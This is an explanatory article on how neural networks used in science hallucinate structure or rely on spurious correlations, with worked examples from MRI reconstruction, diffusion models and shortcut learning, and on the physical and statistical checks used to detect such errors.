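# Hallucination and spurious correlation in neural networks used for scientific discovery, and how physical validation guards against them

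## What neural networks do in scientific analysis and how they go wrong

A neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Scientists use neural networks to turn instrument readings into images, predict the shapes of molecules, estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly, and speed up simulations. The networks are often fast and accurate, but some of their errors are hard to notice. A network can produce realistic-looking content that is false of the object under study, an error that researchers call hallucination. It can also predict well from a spurious correlation, which is a statistical association that does not reflect a causal or physical link. Scientists guard against both problems through physical validation, in which they check the output against physical laws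 or against measurements that the network did not use.

### Training, testing and the edge of the data

Training starts from examples, each of which pairs an input with a correct answer. The network computes its own answer, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, the network's answers closely match those in the examples. The network may have only memorised them, so researchers test it on other examples that they held back from training. To score the test, they need ground truth, meaning correct answers from a source independent of the network.

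The held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a good score shows that the network works on data of that kind. It is weak evidence that the network works on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data, which research often involves.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a neural network can extrapolate, even with a simple function. A network trained on the sine wave between −π and π had an average error of 0.3% of the wave's average size inside that range. Between π and 3π, where the same wave repeats, the error was 156%, which is worse than the 100% error from answering zero every time. A network of the same design that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs more or less give the network the answer. The researchers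 had to supply the knowledge that the wave repeats, because the training range covers only one cycle and one cycle does not show this.

Other curves fit a single cycle almost as well. The polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880 stays within 1.1% of the sine over the training range, but at 3π, where the sine is 0, it is about 800. With noisy measurements, researchers may be unable to tell two such candidates apart. Suppose two candidate laws typically differ by ε inside the training range, and a researcher has n measurements from that range with random noise of typical size σ. Aguilar and colleagues proved that whatever test the researcher runs on those measurements, including scoring on held-out examples, for at least one of the two laws the chance of identifying it correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, 100 measurements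 allow at most a 52% chance, against 50% for a coin toss, and 10,000 allow 69%. A few measurements from just beyond the range, where the two laws start to diverge, can distinguish them better than thousands from inside it.

### The jobs networks do

Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery*, collected examples of neural networks from across the sciences. Some networks reconstruct images. Google researchers, for example, used AI to turn 300 million images of brain tissue from Harvard into an interactive three-dimensional map. Others predict structures. AlphaFold, a family of Google DeepMind models, computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and related models generate proteins that nobody has observed. Networks used for parameter inference estimate a quantity that researchers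 cannot measure directly, such as the internal properties of a complex fluid, from things they can measure, such as its velocity. Networks used for emulation replace a slow simulation with a fast imitation. Particle physicists, for example, are developing networks that generate artificial detector data in place of far longer calculations. Agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps themselves, can run a whole analysis. An early one, The AI Scientist, generates research ideas, runs the experiments and drafts the papers.

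A forward model describes mathematically how an object produces the data that an instrument records. Much image reconstruction and parameter inference works in the other direction, from the recorded data back to the object. This is called an inverse problem, and the data often fit more than one object, which explains much of what goes wrong. Suppose an instrument records only the combined brightness of two neighbouring points, x₁ + x₂, and the reading is 10. The pairs (5, 5) and (10, 0) both fit exactly. To choose between them, a method needs a prior, which is what it assumes, or has learned from training data, about which objects are likely. A network trained on images of smooth tissue will tend to return (5, 5). If the true object was (10, 0), a small bright spot, the network has erased the spot. A network trained on images full of bright spots can make the opposite mistake and add a spot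 to smooth tissue.

### Hallucination and spurious correlation

That added spot is a hallucination. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, cites a real case from medical imaging in which a network drew a fracture-like line across an unbroken bone. Rathkopf sets three conditions for the term. The output must misrepresent the object when specialists read it as they normally read such outputs. The misrepresentation must be unintended, which excludes deliberate simplifications such as a frictionless plane. And the model's own generative process must have produced it, so a network that copies a wrong label from its training data has made a different kind of error.

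Some machine learning researchers instead define a hallucination as an output unlike the training data. Rathkopf rejects this definition because a structure unlike anything in the training data might be a discovery, and a filter built on the definition would discard it. The objection seems right for scientific purposes, but judging an output against the object being studied requires independent knowledge of that object, and Rathkopf accepts that young fields may have too little.

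*Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) gives a simplified explanation of why neural networks invent things rather than merely being inaccurate. In ordinary prediction, the model estimates the average trend in the data, and there are enough constraints to determine one answer. Generation has fewer constraints than unknowns, so a generative model samples from the whole range of plausible answers, including outliers. The same process produces both useful novelty and false detail, and there is no clear boundary between them.

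A network that relies on a spurious correlation may make correct predictions, but for the wrong reasons. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Knees hold no such information, yet on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Confounders are factors linked to both the input and the outcome, which make the two correlate without one causing the other. Here they included the X-ray equipment and the clinical site. Presumably, each clinic's machines left marks on its images and its patients shared local habits. Correcting for the confounders helped only marginally.

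Neural networks can learn to diagnose a disease from shortcuts, features that correlate with it in the training data but are not part of the disease itself. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse, so a network that relies on it can score well on patients already in treatment but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

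In drug research, the identity of the chemist who made a molecule can be a confounder. For *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a model to guess from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. The right author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time. They then gave a second model only those guesses and the identity of a target protein, and had it predict whether the molecule would act on the protein. It scored 0.652 on the scale above, while a comparable model with direct access to the structure scored 0.656. Laboratories have favourite targets and chemical building blocks, so the likely maker of a molecule is a fair clue to what it does. These models were boosted decision trees, a simpler technique than neural networks, but the confounder is in the data, so any method could pick it up. Chemistry may still have played a part,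 because the author guesses came from the structure and Blevins and Quigley could recover much of the structure from them. Nobody can tell from the benchmark score whether a model is relying on chemistry or on clues about who made the molecule.

### Output as hypothesis and output as evidence

The harm a false output does depends on how scientists use it. Burger asks how to use a generative tool so that even an undetected hallucination will not lead to a false discovery. The answer depends largely on whether the output serves as a hypothesis, which a real experiment will test, or as evidence, which directly supports a conclusion.

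Screening candidate proteins is one way to use a neural network to suggest hypotheses. The model discards candidates whose predicted shape would not fit the target, and laboratories test the rest in the usual way. Burger puts two other uses in the same group. Engineers can try out small changes of settings on a digital twin, a detailed running simulation of a system such as a bioreactor. Statisticians can ask counterfactual questions, for example whether a drug would have cured a patient who died in a car accident during the trial. If the model hallucinates, people waste time and money on a bad idea, much as they would on a student's wrong hunch, until the experiment fails. But nobody tests the candidates that the model wrongly discards, so those errors may never be discovered.

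That later experiment does not check generated data used as evidence in the analysis. Researchers in Burger's field, omics, measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once, and a small invented detail can pass unnoticed among them. *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), a summary of Burger's article from CEA, the French research organisation behind it, gives the clearest example. A team comparing patients with healthy people has too few patients, so it generates data for artificial ones. If the generator gives the artificial patients a raised level of some protein, the analysis may identify that protein as a marker for the disease when it is not one.

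Burger thinks it is much safer to generate extra healthy controls, because hallucinations would make the control group more varied, which would hide real differences rather than create false ones. The same reasoning applies to null data, which represent what measurements look like when there is no effect.

A standard test statistic supports this only in part. It divides the difference between the two group averages by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the spread within a group and n the number of people in it. More spread among the controls makes the statistic smaller, but adding artificial controls also raises n₂, which makes it larger. With 20 patients and 20 controls, a spread of 1 in each group and a difference of 0.5, the statistic is 1.6, below the value of about 2 that researchers usually require. Adding 180 artificial controls with the same average and spread raises it to 2.1. The increase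 is justified if the generator learned from many other healthy people, and CEA points out that data on healthy people are more plentiful. If it learned only from the same 20, the team has in effect counted them ten times. A generator that shifts the controls' average would do more damage, and Burger's argument assumes that the generated data have no obvious bias.

Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity at each spot in a slice of tissue. The readings are often sparse, so researchers use models to fill in the missing values, which looks more innocent than adding invented patients to a study. *From descriptive to generative*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that the filled-in signals need independent validation before anyone interprets them as discoveries. Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that the usual problem is real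 data that a long chain of computation has distorted. An investigator who does not understand how the generative step works will have trouble noticing the distortion. It can also hide a real effect.

There is also no fixed line between hypothesis and evidence. Rathkopf argues that scientists decide which predictions deserve attention partly by how reliable they already think the model is, so reliability matters well before any experiment. Rathkopf proposes adding checks around the network that filter its output or qualify how people interpret it.

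### When a check is informative

Such checks vary widely in usefulness. SEEDS, a generative weather model that Rathkopf discusses, starts from a few conventional forecasts and produces hundreds more global weather maps. In the real atmosphere, the thickness of the air between two pressure levels is very nearly proportional to its average temperature. A generated map could combine a plausible temperature with a plausible thickness and still break that rule. A program that compares the two values would catch the error, but one that only checks each value against its usual range would miss it. The developers of SEEDS ran a few coherence checks on individual maps and acknowledged that they could not rule out hallucinations in them.

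When an output passes a check, the odds that it is right are multiplied by P(pass | right)/P(pass | wrong). If right outputs always pass and only one wrong output in twenty does, the odds rise twentyfold. If every wrong output passes too, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Comparing a reconstruction with the recorded data has this weakness in the two-point example, where (5, 5) and (10, 0) both reproduce the reading of 10.

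An accuracy score is informative only if a model that had learned the wrong thing could score lower. Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, trained boosted-tree models to pick out the most efficient tenth of perovskites, a class of solar-cell material. A model that used chemical composition was right 89.9% of the time, and one that used only guesses about the author, journal and year of publication was right 90.0% of the time. Jablonka concludes that accuracy is ambiguous evidence until someone has tested the rival explanations, and adds that the size of the effect depends on the measure. Accuracy is almost uninformative here because nine in ten materials are outside the top tenth, so a model that had learned no chemistry could be right about 90% of the time by always answering "no".

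## Why image reconstruction networks invent structure

When an instrument records too little data to determine an image, the reconstruction method has to supply the rest. Researchers have studied this most closely in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the image varies at coarser and finer scales, and a computer converts them into a picture. Recording every frequency would take hours, so scanners skip many of them and software estimates the missing information. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces two published examples of the errors that can result. One network added a groove to the surface of the brain in an image, and another removed the signs of a torn meniscus from a knee image. Better training can make such errors less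 common, but no reconstruction method can rule out those that follow from the missing data.

### What the data leave open

An inverse problem has the form y = f(x) + e, where x is the object, f is the forward model, e is noise and y is the recorded data. The null space is the set of changes to the object that leave the recorded data unchanged. The feasible set of a measurement contains every plausible object that could have produced it, given how large the noise can be. A reconstruction is data-consistent if applying the forward model to it reproduces the recorded data to within the noise.

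Suppose a noiseless detector records only the sum of two pixels, y = x₁ + x₂, and only two objects are plausible: (3, 1), which has contrast between its pixels, and (2, 2), which is uniform. Both give y = 4, so both are in the feasible set, and their difference, (1, −1), is in the null space. A network that returns (3, 1) whenever the reading is 4 reconstructs the first object correctly but invents contrast in the second. The data error is zero in both cases, because 3 + 1 = 4.

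Any image is the sum of a measured part, which the data determine, and a null part, which they do not. Here the measured part gives both pixels their average value, so (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) + (1, −1). The reading of 4 determines the (2, 2) but contains no information about how much of (1, −1) to add, so that amount comes entirely from the prior.

A better network would not solve this, because any network receives the same reading for both objects and so gives the same answer. The objects are √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, apart. The distances from the answer to each object therefore add up to at least 1.41, so one of them is at least 0.71. The safest answer is the midpoint, (2.5, 1.5), which is off by 0.71 either way. A network trained to minimise the average squared error on equal numbers of both objects would learn to give it. In a real picture, this kind of compromise looks like blur.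 A network that always returns a sharp, plausible image must return either (3, 1) or (2, 2), and if it returns the wrong one, the error is the full 1.41.

In practice, null spaces are large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an MRI image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 65,536 unknowns. A scanner that records a quarter of the frequencies takes 16,384 measurements, which leaves a null space, or kernel, of 49,152 dimensions. Most changes in those dimensions would make the image stop looking like a brain, and a good prior excludes them, but the dangerous changes turn one plausible brain image into another.

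A feature that the instrument records very faintly causes much the same trouble as one it misses entirely. Suppose a second detector records (x₁ − x₂)/1000. Every change in x₁ or x₂ now affects the data, so the null space contains only zero. But this detector reads 0.002 for (3, 1) and 0 for (2, 2), and noise of 0.01 would hide the difference.

### The hallucination map

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses the split into measured and null parts to define hallucination formally. Its null-space hallucination map is the null part of the reconstruction minus the null part of the true object, pixel by pixel. If a network returns (3, 1) for the object (2, 2), the map is (1, −1) − (0, 0) = (1, −1), which is the invented contrast. In the paper, the null part includes features that the instrument records too faintly to recover.

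A companion map compares the measured part of the network's output with an estimate computed directly from the data. If the network had returned (3, 2), its measured part would be (2.5, 2.5). The data give (2, 2), so this map would show an error of 0.5 in each pixel.

Bhadra and colleagues designed the hallucination map to isolate errors that come from the prior. An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, also includes errors from noise and from a wrong forward model. In their simulated scans, they added a disturbance to the data that the reconstruction methods did not account for. It produced the same false structure in the images from all three methods tested. The structure appeared in the error map but not in the hallucination map, so even if it looked real, it was not a hallucination by their definition.

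The definition also misses some errors. Bhadra and colleagues set the map to zero wherever the reconstruction has no null part, so that a method that adds nothing to the data cannot count as hallucinating. If a network returns (2, 2) for the object (3, 1), the map is blank, although the network has erased a real difference between the two values. This rarely matters in practice, because the null part of a real network's output is seldom exactly zero.

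In their main test, they trained a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, on 2,500 images of adult brains, with simulated scans that kept one frequency in three. They then tested it on 69 other adult images and, as out-of-distribution objects, 69 images from children who had had surgery for epilepsy. They compared it with total variation, which favours images with few abrupt changes, and deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to each scan separately. Neither of these methods needs training images.

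Each reconstruction was scored by its structural similarity to the truth within the regions that the hallucination maps picked out, with 1 being a perfect match. On adults, the U-Net had a median of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for total variation and 0.73 for deep image prior. On children, its median fell to 0.75, about level with total variation at 0.73 and deep image prior at 0.76. In one example, the U-Net produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the test does not show how much of the drop was due to anatomy.

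The map requires the null part of the true object, which a scan does not record. Developers can compute the map in simulations, or from scans that recorded everything, but a hospital cannot compute it for a new patient. The companion map needs no ground truth, but it shows no error when a network's output is consistent with the data, and such a network can still return (3, 1) when the true object is (2, 2).

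### Why accuracy on one object forces errors on another

Gottschling and colleagues asked when a reconstruction method must produce false detail. Their theorems apply to any method, whether or not it uses a neural network. The simplest theorem is about what they call detail transfer.

Suppose an instrument barely records a detail d, so that adding d to an object x changes the data by at most a small amount δ. Suppose also that a reconstruction method recovers x + d to within δ and is stable, meaning that a change of size s in the data changes its output by at most L × s. If the method then receives data from x alone, with any noise up to δ, its output lies within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, so it adds the detail to an object that does not have it.

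The detail changes the data by at most δ and the noise by at most another δ, so the data from the two objects differ by at most 2δ. By stability, the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The output for the detailed object is within δ of x + d, so the output for the plain object is within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the picture of the plain object is within 0.03 of a picture that contains the detail. The false detail follows from the method's stability and its accuracy on the detailed object, not from any obvious malfunction.

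Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image to which they had added two drawings. They designed one, a Mickey Mouse figure, to lie in the null space of a scan that keeps 20% of the frequencies, so that it would not affect the data. The other, a thumb, strongly affected the data. When they gave the network data from the same brain without either drawing, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. A small tumour that hardly affects the data could lead to similar errors. A network that has learned to reconstruct the tumour may add it to images of healthy patients, and one that has learned the healthy image may leave it out for a patient who has it.

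A further theorem shows that a good score on any finite set of images is not enough, so adding training images or making the test stricter does not solve the problem. If a method has a small error on such a set, there are infinitely many larger collections that contain the set and on which the method gets a faint detail wrong for every object outside the original set. The original set can include both training and test images, so this failure differs from overfitting, in which a network does well in training and badly in testing.

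The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds, because its proof constructs the larger collections artificially, by adding many variants of the same faint detail to one of the known images. Nobody has shown that images of human brains form such a collection. Gottschling and colleagues also proved that a method with full knowledge of such a collection could avoid the errors, but their proof uses noise-free data, in which the variants still differ very slightly.

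A method meant to avoid detail transfer could also be made highly sensitive to the faint trace that a detail leaves in the data, but this would make it unstable. Suppose that two objects are a distance D apart, that their data differ by at most η, and that a method reconstructs both to within η. Gottschling and colleagues proved that, for some small change in the data, the output must change at least (D − 2η)/η times as much. For objects 1.41 apart and η = 0.01, this factor is about 139. Noise of 0.01 can then switch the output from one object to the other, which is another source of false detail.

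One experiment illustrated the trade-off between accuracy and stability with three networks trained on the same images, using data with no noise, a little noise or a lot. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

The theorems also cover random noise. If one particular disturbance of the data triggers a false detail, so do all disturbances close enough to it, and random noise will sometimes be one of these. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not rare events, but for noise in general they proved only that the probability is above zero, which could mean one scan in ten or one in a billion. They also show an example in which ordinary random noise caused a network to erase a feature of an image.

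These results need not apply to some older methods, which assume that the image is sparse, meaning that a few numbers describe it almost completely in some suitable representation. If the instrument never produces nearly the same data from two clearly different sparse images, the conditions for detail transfer cannot arise among those images. This guarantee does not extend to objects that are not close to sparse.

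### Limits that hold for every method

The detail transfer that Gottschling and colleagues described is a sufficient condition for hallucination. If a method is accurate enough on one object, it must produce false detail on another. In May 2026, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues added a necessary condition and extended the theory to nonlinear forward models in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. They assume that noise is additive and always smaller than a known bound ε, and that the plausible objects form a known, bounded set. For the main results, they also assume that the method always returns a plausible object that is consistent with the data.

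Let η be an error no larger than half the size of the detail d. Under these assumptions, a method transfers d onto the plain object x over a given range of noise if and only if it returns exactly x + d for at least one reading that both x and x + d could have produced, and its output is within η of x + d for every reading in the range. In the two-pixel example, a network that always returns (3, 1) for a reading of 4 meets both conditions, so it must add a contrast to (2, 2).

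Both conditions concern only how the method treats the object that has the detail, so researchers can test for the problem using known objects, without the ground truth for the scan in question. They still have to establish that removing the detail would leave a plausible object.

The theory also limits which false details can pass a data-consistency check. Such a detail can change the noise-free data by at most 2ε, because the true object and the reconstruction must each agree with the reading to within ε. With ε = 0.1, a consistent network could turn (2, 2) into (3, 1), but not into (3, 2), which would change the sum by 1.

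Within the null space, a false detail cannot be larger than the diameter of the feasible set, which is the greatest distance between any two objects in it. The largest diameter over all possible readings is the worst-case kernel size. A consistent method that returns only plausible objects never makes an error larger than this, and no method can guarantee an error smaller than half of it. In the two-pixel example, the worst-case kernel size is 1.41, so the best possible guarantee lies between 0.71 and 1.41.

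Iagaru and colleagues then proved that small false details are unavoidable. If a reading's feasible set has a diameter D above zero, then for any size η below D/2, a method that gives a single plausible and consistent answer transfers a false detail of size η onto at least one object in the set. The reason is the same as for the two pixels. Two objects in the set are a distance D apart, so a single answer cannot be closer than D/2 to both.

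The result also holds for a method so stable that noise never changes its output by more than η, even if the method is not consistent with the data. Engineers often add noise to training data to make networks more stable, but Iagaru and colleagues point out that this does not protect against hallucination. To reduce the unavoidable error, scientists have to shrink the feasible sets, either by measuring more or by finding good reasons to exclude some candidates.

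"Small" here means small relative to the feasible set, and a small detail may still matter a great deal to a patient. Iagaru and colleagues added a realistic-looking cyst to a brain image in a form that left the data of an eight-times-faster scan almost unchanged, and a U-Net's reconstruction did not show it. A mass that they tried to add in the same way clearly changed the data, so a consistent network could not have invented it. "Unavoidable" means that for every ambiguous reading, there is some plausible object that the method gets wrong, not that every image contains a false detail. The frequency of false details depends on how common the misrepresented objects are, and these theorems do not include probabilities.

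Iagaru and colleagues showed how a little noise can create ambiguity by shrinking images of handwritten digits and training networks to restore them. No two digits in the collection had exactly the same shrunken version, so without noise each shrunken image matched only one original. The network trained on noise-free images produced no visible hallucinations in 100 test images. But the most similar shrunken images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of size 0.3 or 0.6, which is negligible compared with a whole image, was enough to make them hard to tell apart. Networks trained with that noise sometimes drew the wrong digit, such as a 9 in place of a 4, and the errors were more frequent and worse at the higher noise level.

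The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the set of plausible objects is known. Researchers usually have only a collection of examples. If they find two very different examples that fit the same data, this proves that the data are ambiguous, and half the distance between the two is a lower limit on the worst-case error. If they find none, an example missing from the collection may still fit the data, so the collection cannot provide an upper limit. Researchers also have no general way to verify that a network's output is plausible. The results depend, too, on how they measure distance. A lesion may hardly change an average over the whole image, so Iagaru and colleagues measured errors within small regions of interest. Their detection algorithms also rely on this choice.

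### What diffusion models change

Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the clean image. To use such a model for reconstruction, researchers add a correction that steers each step towards images that match the recorded data. Diffusion posterior sampling is a widely used method of this type. *HalluGen* (2025) builds on it to produce hallucinations on purpose, so that researchers can test methods for detecting them.

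Another scheme, the denoising diffusion null-space model, takes the measured part of the image from the data and only the null part from the network's guess. Suppose the measured sum of two pixels is 4 and the network's guess is (3.4, 1), which adds up to 4.4. The guess splits into (2.2, 2.2) + (1.2, −1.2). The scheme replaces the first part with (2, 2) and keeps the second, which gives (3.2, 0.8). The pixels now add up to 4, and the difference between them is still 2.4, as in the network's guess.

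The main advantage of diffusion models is that they can give different answers for the same data, because each run starts from different noise. For a reading of 4, one run may end at (3, 1) and another at (2, 2). The user can then see that the data do not determine whether there is a contrast between the two values, which a single output would not show.

However, the mix of answers depends on the prior. If nine in ten training objects had the contrast, an ideal model would return (3, 1) in 90% of runs. About 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), ten runs would all show the contrast, and a user might take the agreement as confirmation. If all the training objects had the contrast, the runs would always agree, and they would all be wrong for the object (2, 2).

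The theory of Iagaru and colleagues also covers models that give several answers to one reading. It treats those answers as a set and measures error by the worst of them. The theorem on unavoidable details requires a single answer or a tight cluster, so it may not apply to a model whose answers spread widely across the feasible set. But the limit on worst-case error still applies. Whichever answer a scientist picks, some plausible object differs from it by at least half the diameter of the feasible set.

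Iagaru and colleagues also tested a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images from a resolution of 10 metres to 2.5 metres. They changed details in a sharp image in a way that hardly affected the coarse version, treated the changed image as the truth, and ran the model 11 times. The results resembled those for the original image. The researchers note that the answers in such a set can differ from one another without any of them matching the truth.

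The step-by-step process can also drift away from plausible images. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) reports that corrections are volatile in the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise, and sometimes push the process towards an out-of-distribution result. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visibly implausible artefacts from plausible details that the measurement does not support, and treats the latter as the greater concern. These details can persist through every correction, which is expected for anything in the null space because corrections based on the data have no effect there.

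### Triggering false detail with small changes to the data

Buğday and colleagues tested how small a change in MRI data can trigger a hallucination. They used knee and brain scans from fastMRI, a large public collection, and two networks that other researchers had already trained: a U-Net, and a variational network, which repeatedly compares its image with the recorded data.

For each scan, Buğday and colleagues drew a short white line in the middle of the network's normal reconstruction and used the result as a target. An algorithm then adjusted the data in 150 small steps intended to make the network add the line without changing the rest of the image. A strict cap on the size of every adjustment kept the change invisible in the input. When the researchers converted the original and altered data directly into images, without a network, the images differed by only 1–2% on average.

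The reconstructions differed far more. The average difference for the U-Net was 23% on knee scans recorded with several receiver coils and 76% on brain scans, while for the variational network it was 42% on the knees and 10% on the brains. The results varied greatly from scan to scan, particularly for the U-Net on brains, so a few extreme cases may account for much of the 76%. The damage often spread well beyond the line. The joint changed shape in knee images, and marks that looked like grooves appeared in brain images where no grooves existed. Buğday and colleagues judged the images themselves, and a panel of radiologists might have found some of the distortions less convincing.

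Here a slight change in the data produced a large change in the image, which is the instability that Gottschling and colleagues linked to high accuracy. The hallucination in the two-pixel example arose differently, with a perfectly stable network and identical data.

Buğday and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. Their experiment does not establish this, because an algorithm searched for each disturbance. In data with n independent values, random noise typically has only about 1/√n of its size in any one chosen direction, or 0.3% for 100,000 values, so the noise in a scan is very unlikely to reproduce one particular disturbance. But many different disturbances may each trigger some false detail, and nobody has counted them. To measure how often random noise causes hallucinations, researchers would have to add realistic noise to many scans and compare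 the reconstructions with the true images.

They also tried to detect the altered scans. They reconstructed each scan again with total variation, a classical method they expected not to hallucinate, and measured how much the network's image differed from the result. Three standard measures of image quality, including structural similarity, gave almost the same range of values for altered and unaltered scans. This is probably because the two methods produce somewhat different images anyway, and a short line adds little to the total difference.

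Researchers also disagree about whether classical methods are a safe reference. Buğday and colleagues cite one study that found total variation as vulnerable as neural networks to disturbances designed for it, and another that found total variation provably robust and the networks resilient too. In their own work, they compared only images and did not compute what data the altered reconstructions would have produced. A data-consistency check might therefore have caught the false lines whose measured part was too large for the noise to explain.

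## How invented structure in images is detected

A reconstruction can match the recorded data and still contain false detail, so scientists need information beyond that data to check it. Sometimes they have only a collection of other plausible objects to compare it with. Test images with known answers, or a more complete scan of the same object, allow stronger checks, but scientists rarely have these for the object they are studying.

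### Searching for other objects that fit the data

Iagaru and colleagues designed two algorithms that estimate the diameter of the feasible set for a given reading without needing ground truth. The user supplies the reading, a collection of plausible objects, a forward model and a limit on the noise.

The first algorithm applies the forward model to every object in the collection, keeps the objects whose simulated data match the reading to within the noise limit, and calculates the distance between each pair of them. The second algorithm takes the largest of these distances as the estimated diameter. Suppose a detector that adds two pixels reads 4, with noise below 0.2, and the collection contains (3, 1), (2, 2), (2.1, 2) and (4, 1). Their sums are 4, 4, 4.1 and 5, so the first three fit. The most distant pair is (3, 1) and (2, 2), so the estimated diameter is 1.41 and the worst-case error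 is at least half of that.

An expert then looks at the most distant pair. If both look realistic and only one contains a tumour, the expert cannot tell from the reading whether the tumour is there. An incomplete collection can make the estimated diameter too small. Iagaru and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the collection grows, provided that random sampling can reach every part of the plausible set. If nothing in the collection fits the reading, the method gives no answer.

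The search failed on MRI because the image collection was too sparse to contain two brains whose scan data differed only by noise. Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 brain images and simulated a scan eight times faster than a full one. They did not know a realistic noise limit, so they looked for the pairs of images with the most similar data. Even for the closest pairs, a U-Net reconstructed details that were in one image and not in the other, so the differences in the data were signal rather than noise.

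The method worked better on satellite images when the researchers compared small patches instead of whole images. They had only 179 pairs of sharp and coarse images, and two whole landscapes almost never match. They therefore cut the sharp images into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 metres across, which is valid because each coarse pixel depends only on the sharp pixels close to it. Many coarse patches now matched several different sharp ones. For each coarse patch, the researchers took the two matching sharp patches that differed most, measured a diffusion model's error against each, and kept the larger error. This was often close to the minimum possible, which is half the difference between the two matches, suggesting that the model was producing a blurred compromise. But because a patch carries no information about its surroundings, the search may return farmland as an alternative in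 the middle of a forest, even though the whole image would show that to be unlikely.

For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues built the alternatives by hand. The user takes a detail from another image, such as a cyst, and places it over the reconstruction. The software computes the change this would make, keeps only the null part, adds it to the reconstruction and smooths the edges. The new image fits the data about as well as the old one. If it looks realistic and the cyst is still recognisable, the network could have missed a cyst there. If the cyst has become an implausible smear, the data rule it out.

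With the two-pixel detector, a user can test whether the reconstruction (2, 2) might really be (3, 1) by adding (1, −1). This change lies entirely in the null space, so all of it is kept. Testing for a bright spot, (5, 2), would require adding (3, 0), but only the null-space part of that change, (1.5, −1.5), is kept. The result is (3.5, 0.5) instead of the intended spot.

In one satellite image, the researchers replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in poor condition. This hardly changed the coarse version of the image, so no method could tell from that version which condition was true. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the houses only blurred. Houses affect the coarse image, so a data-consistent reconstruction can be trusted to show something there.

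Iagaru and colleagues also used this technique to make 2,000 pairs of brain images that differed in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, and excluded poor matches, which left 1,686 pairs. The U-Net's worst error on a pair was usually above the theoretical minimum but of the same order of magnitude. It sometimes exceeded the distance between the two images, which can happen because the pair is only part of the feasible set. The technique requires a known, linear forward model and tests only the details that someone thinks to try.

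### Calibrating on images with known answers

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, treat an error as a likely hallucination if it is larger than the network's normal range of error at that point in an image. To measure errors, they split each image into wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes, positions and directions. An invented texture tends to be concentrated in a few wavelets, while noise spreads across all of them, so the texture stands out more clearly than it would if errors were measured pixel by pixel.

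They set the limit for each wavelet by conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to calculate a margin of error that will hold with a chosen frequency. The method assumes no particular distribution of errors. It starts with a rough margin for each prediction and a set of calibration images with known answers. For each calibration image, the software finds the factor that would scale the rough margin to cover the actual error. If the rough margin is 2 and the error is 3, the factor is 1.5.

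The software then sorts the factors from smallest to largest. With N calibration images and a permitted miss rate of α, it chooses the factor at position (1 − α)(N + 1). For 99 images and a miss rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest. If that factor is 1.8, a rough margin of 2 becomes 3.6.

A new image from the same source also has a factor, but it is unknown. This factor is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of being among the top ten, in which case the error exceeds the margin. This does not hold for an out-of-distribution image, because its factor is not equally likely to take every place.

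The CHEM score is the amount by which errors exceed their margins, averaged over all wavelets and test images. With a margin of 3.6, an error of 4 contributes 0.4 and an error of 3 contributes nothing. In their experiments, Li and colleagues permitted a miss rate of 1% and capped each contribution at 1 so that no single wavelet could dominate the score.

Computing the score requires the true image, so CHEM can compare networks on test images but cannot score a new observation. The score can also stay low when a network adds the same false texture to nearly every galaxy, because the calibration widens the margins until they cover the texture. A low score therefore shows that a network rarely makes errors far beyond its usual ones, which may include invented structure.

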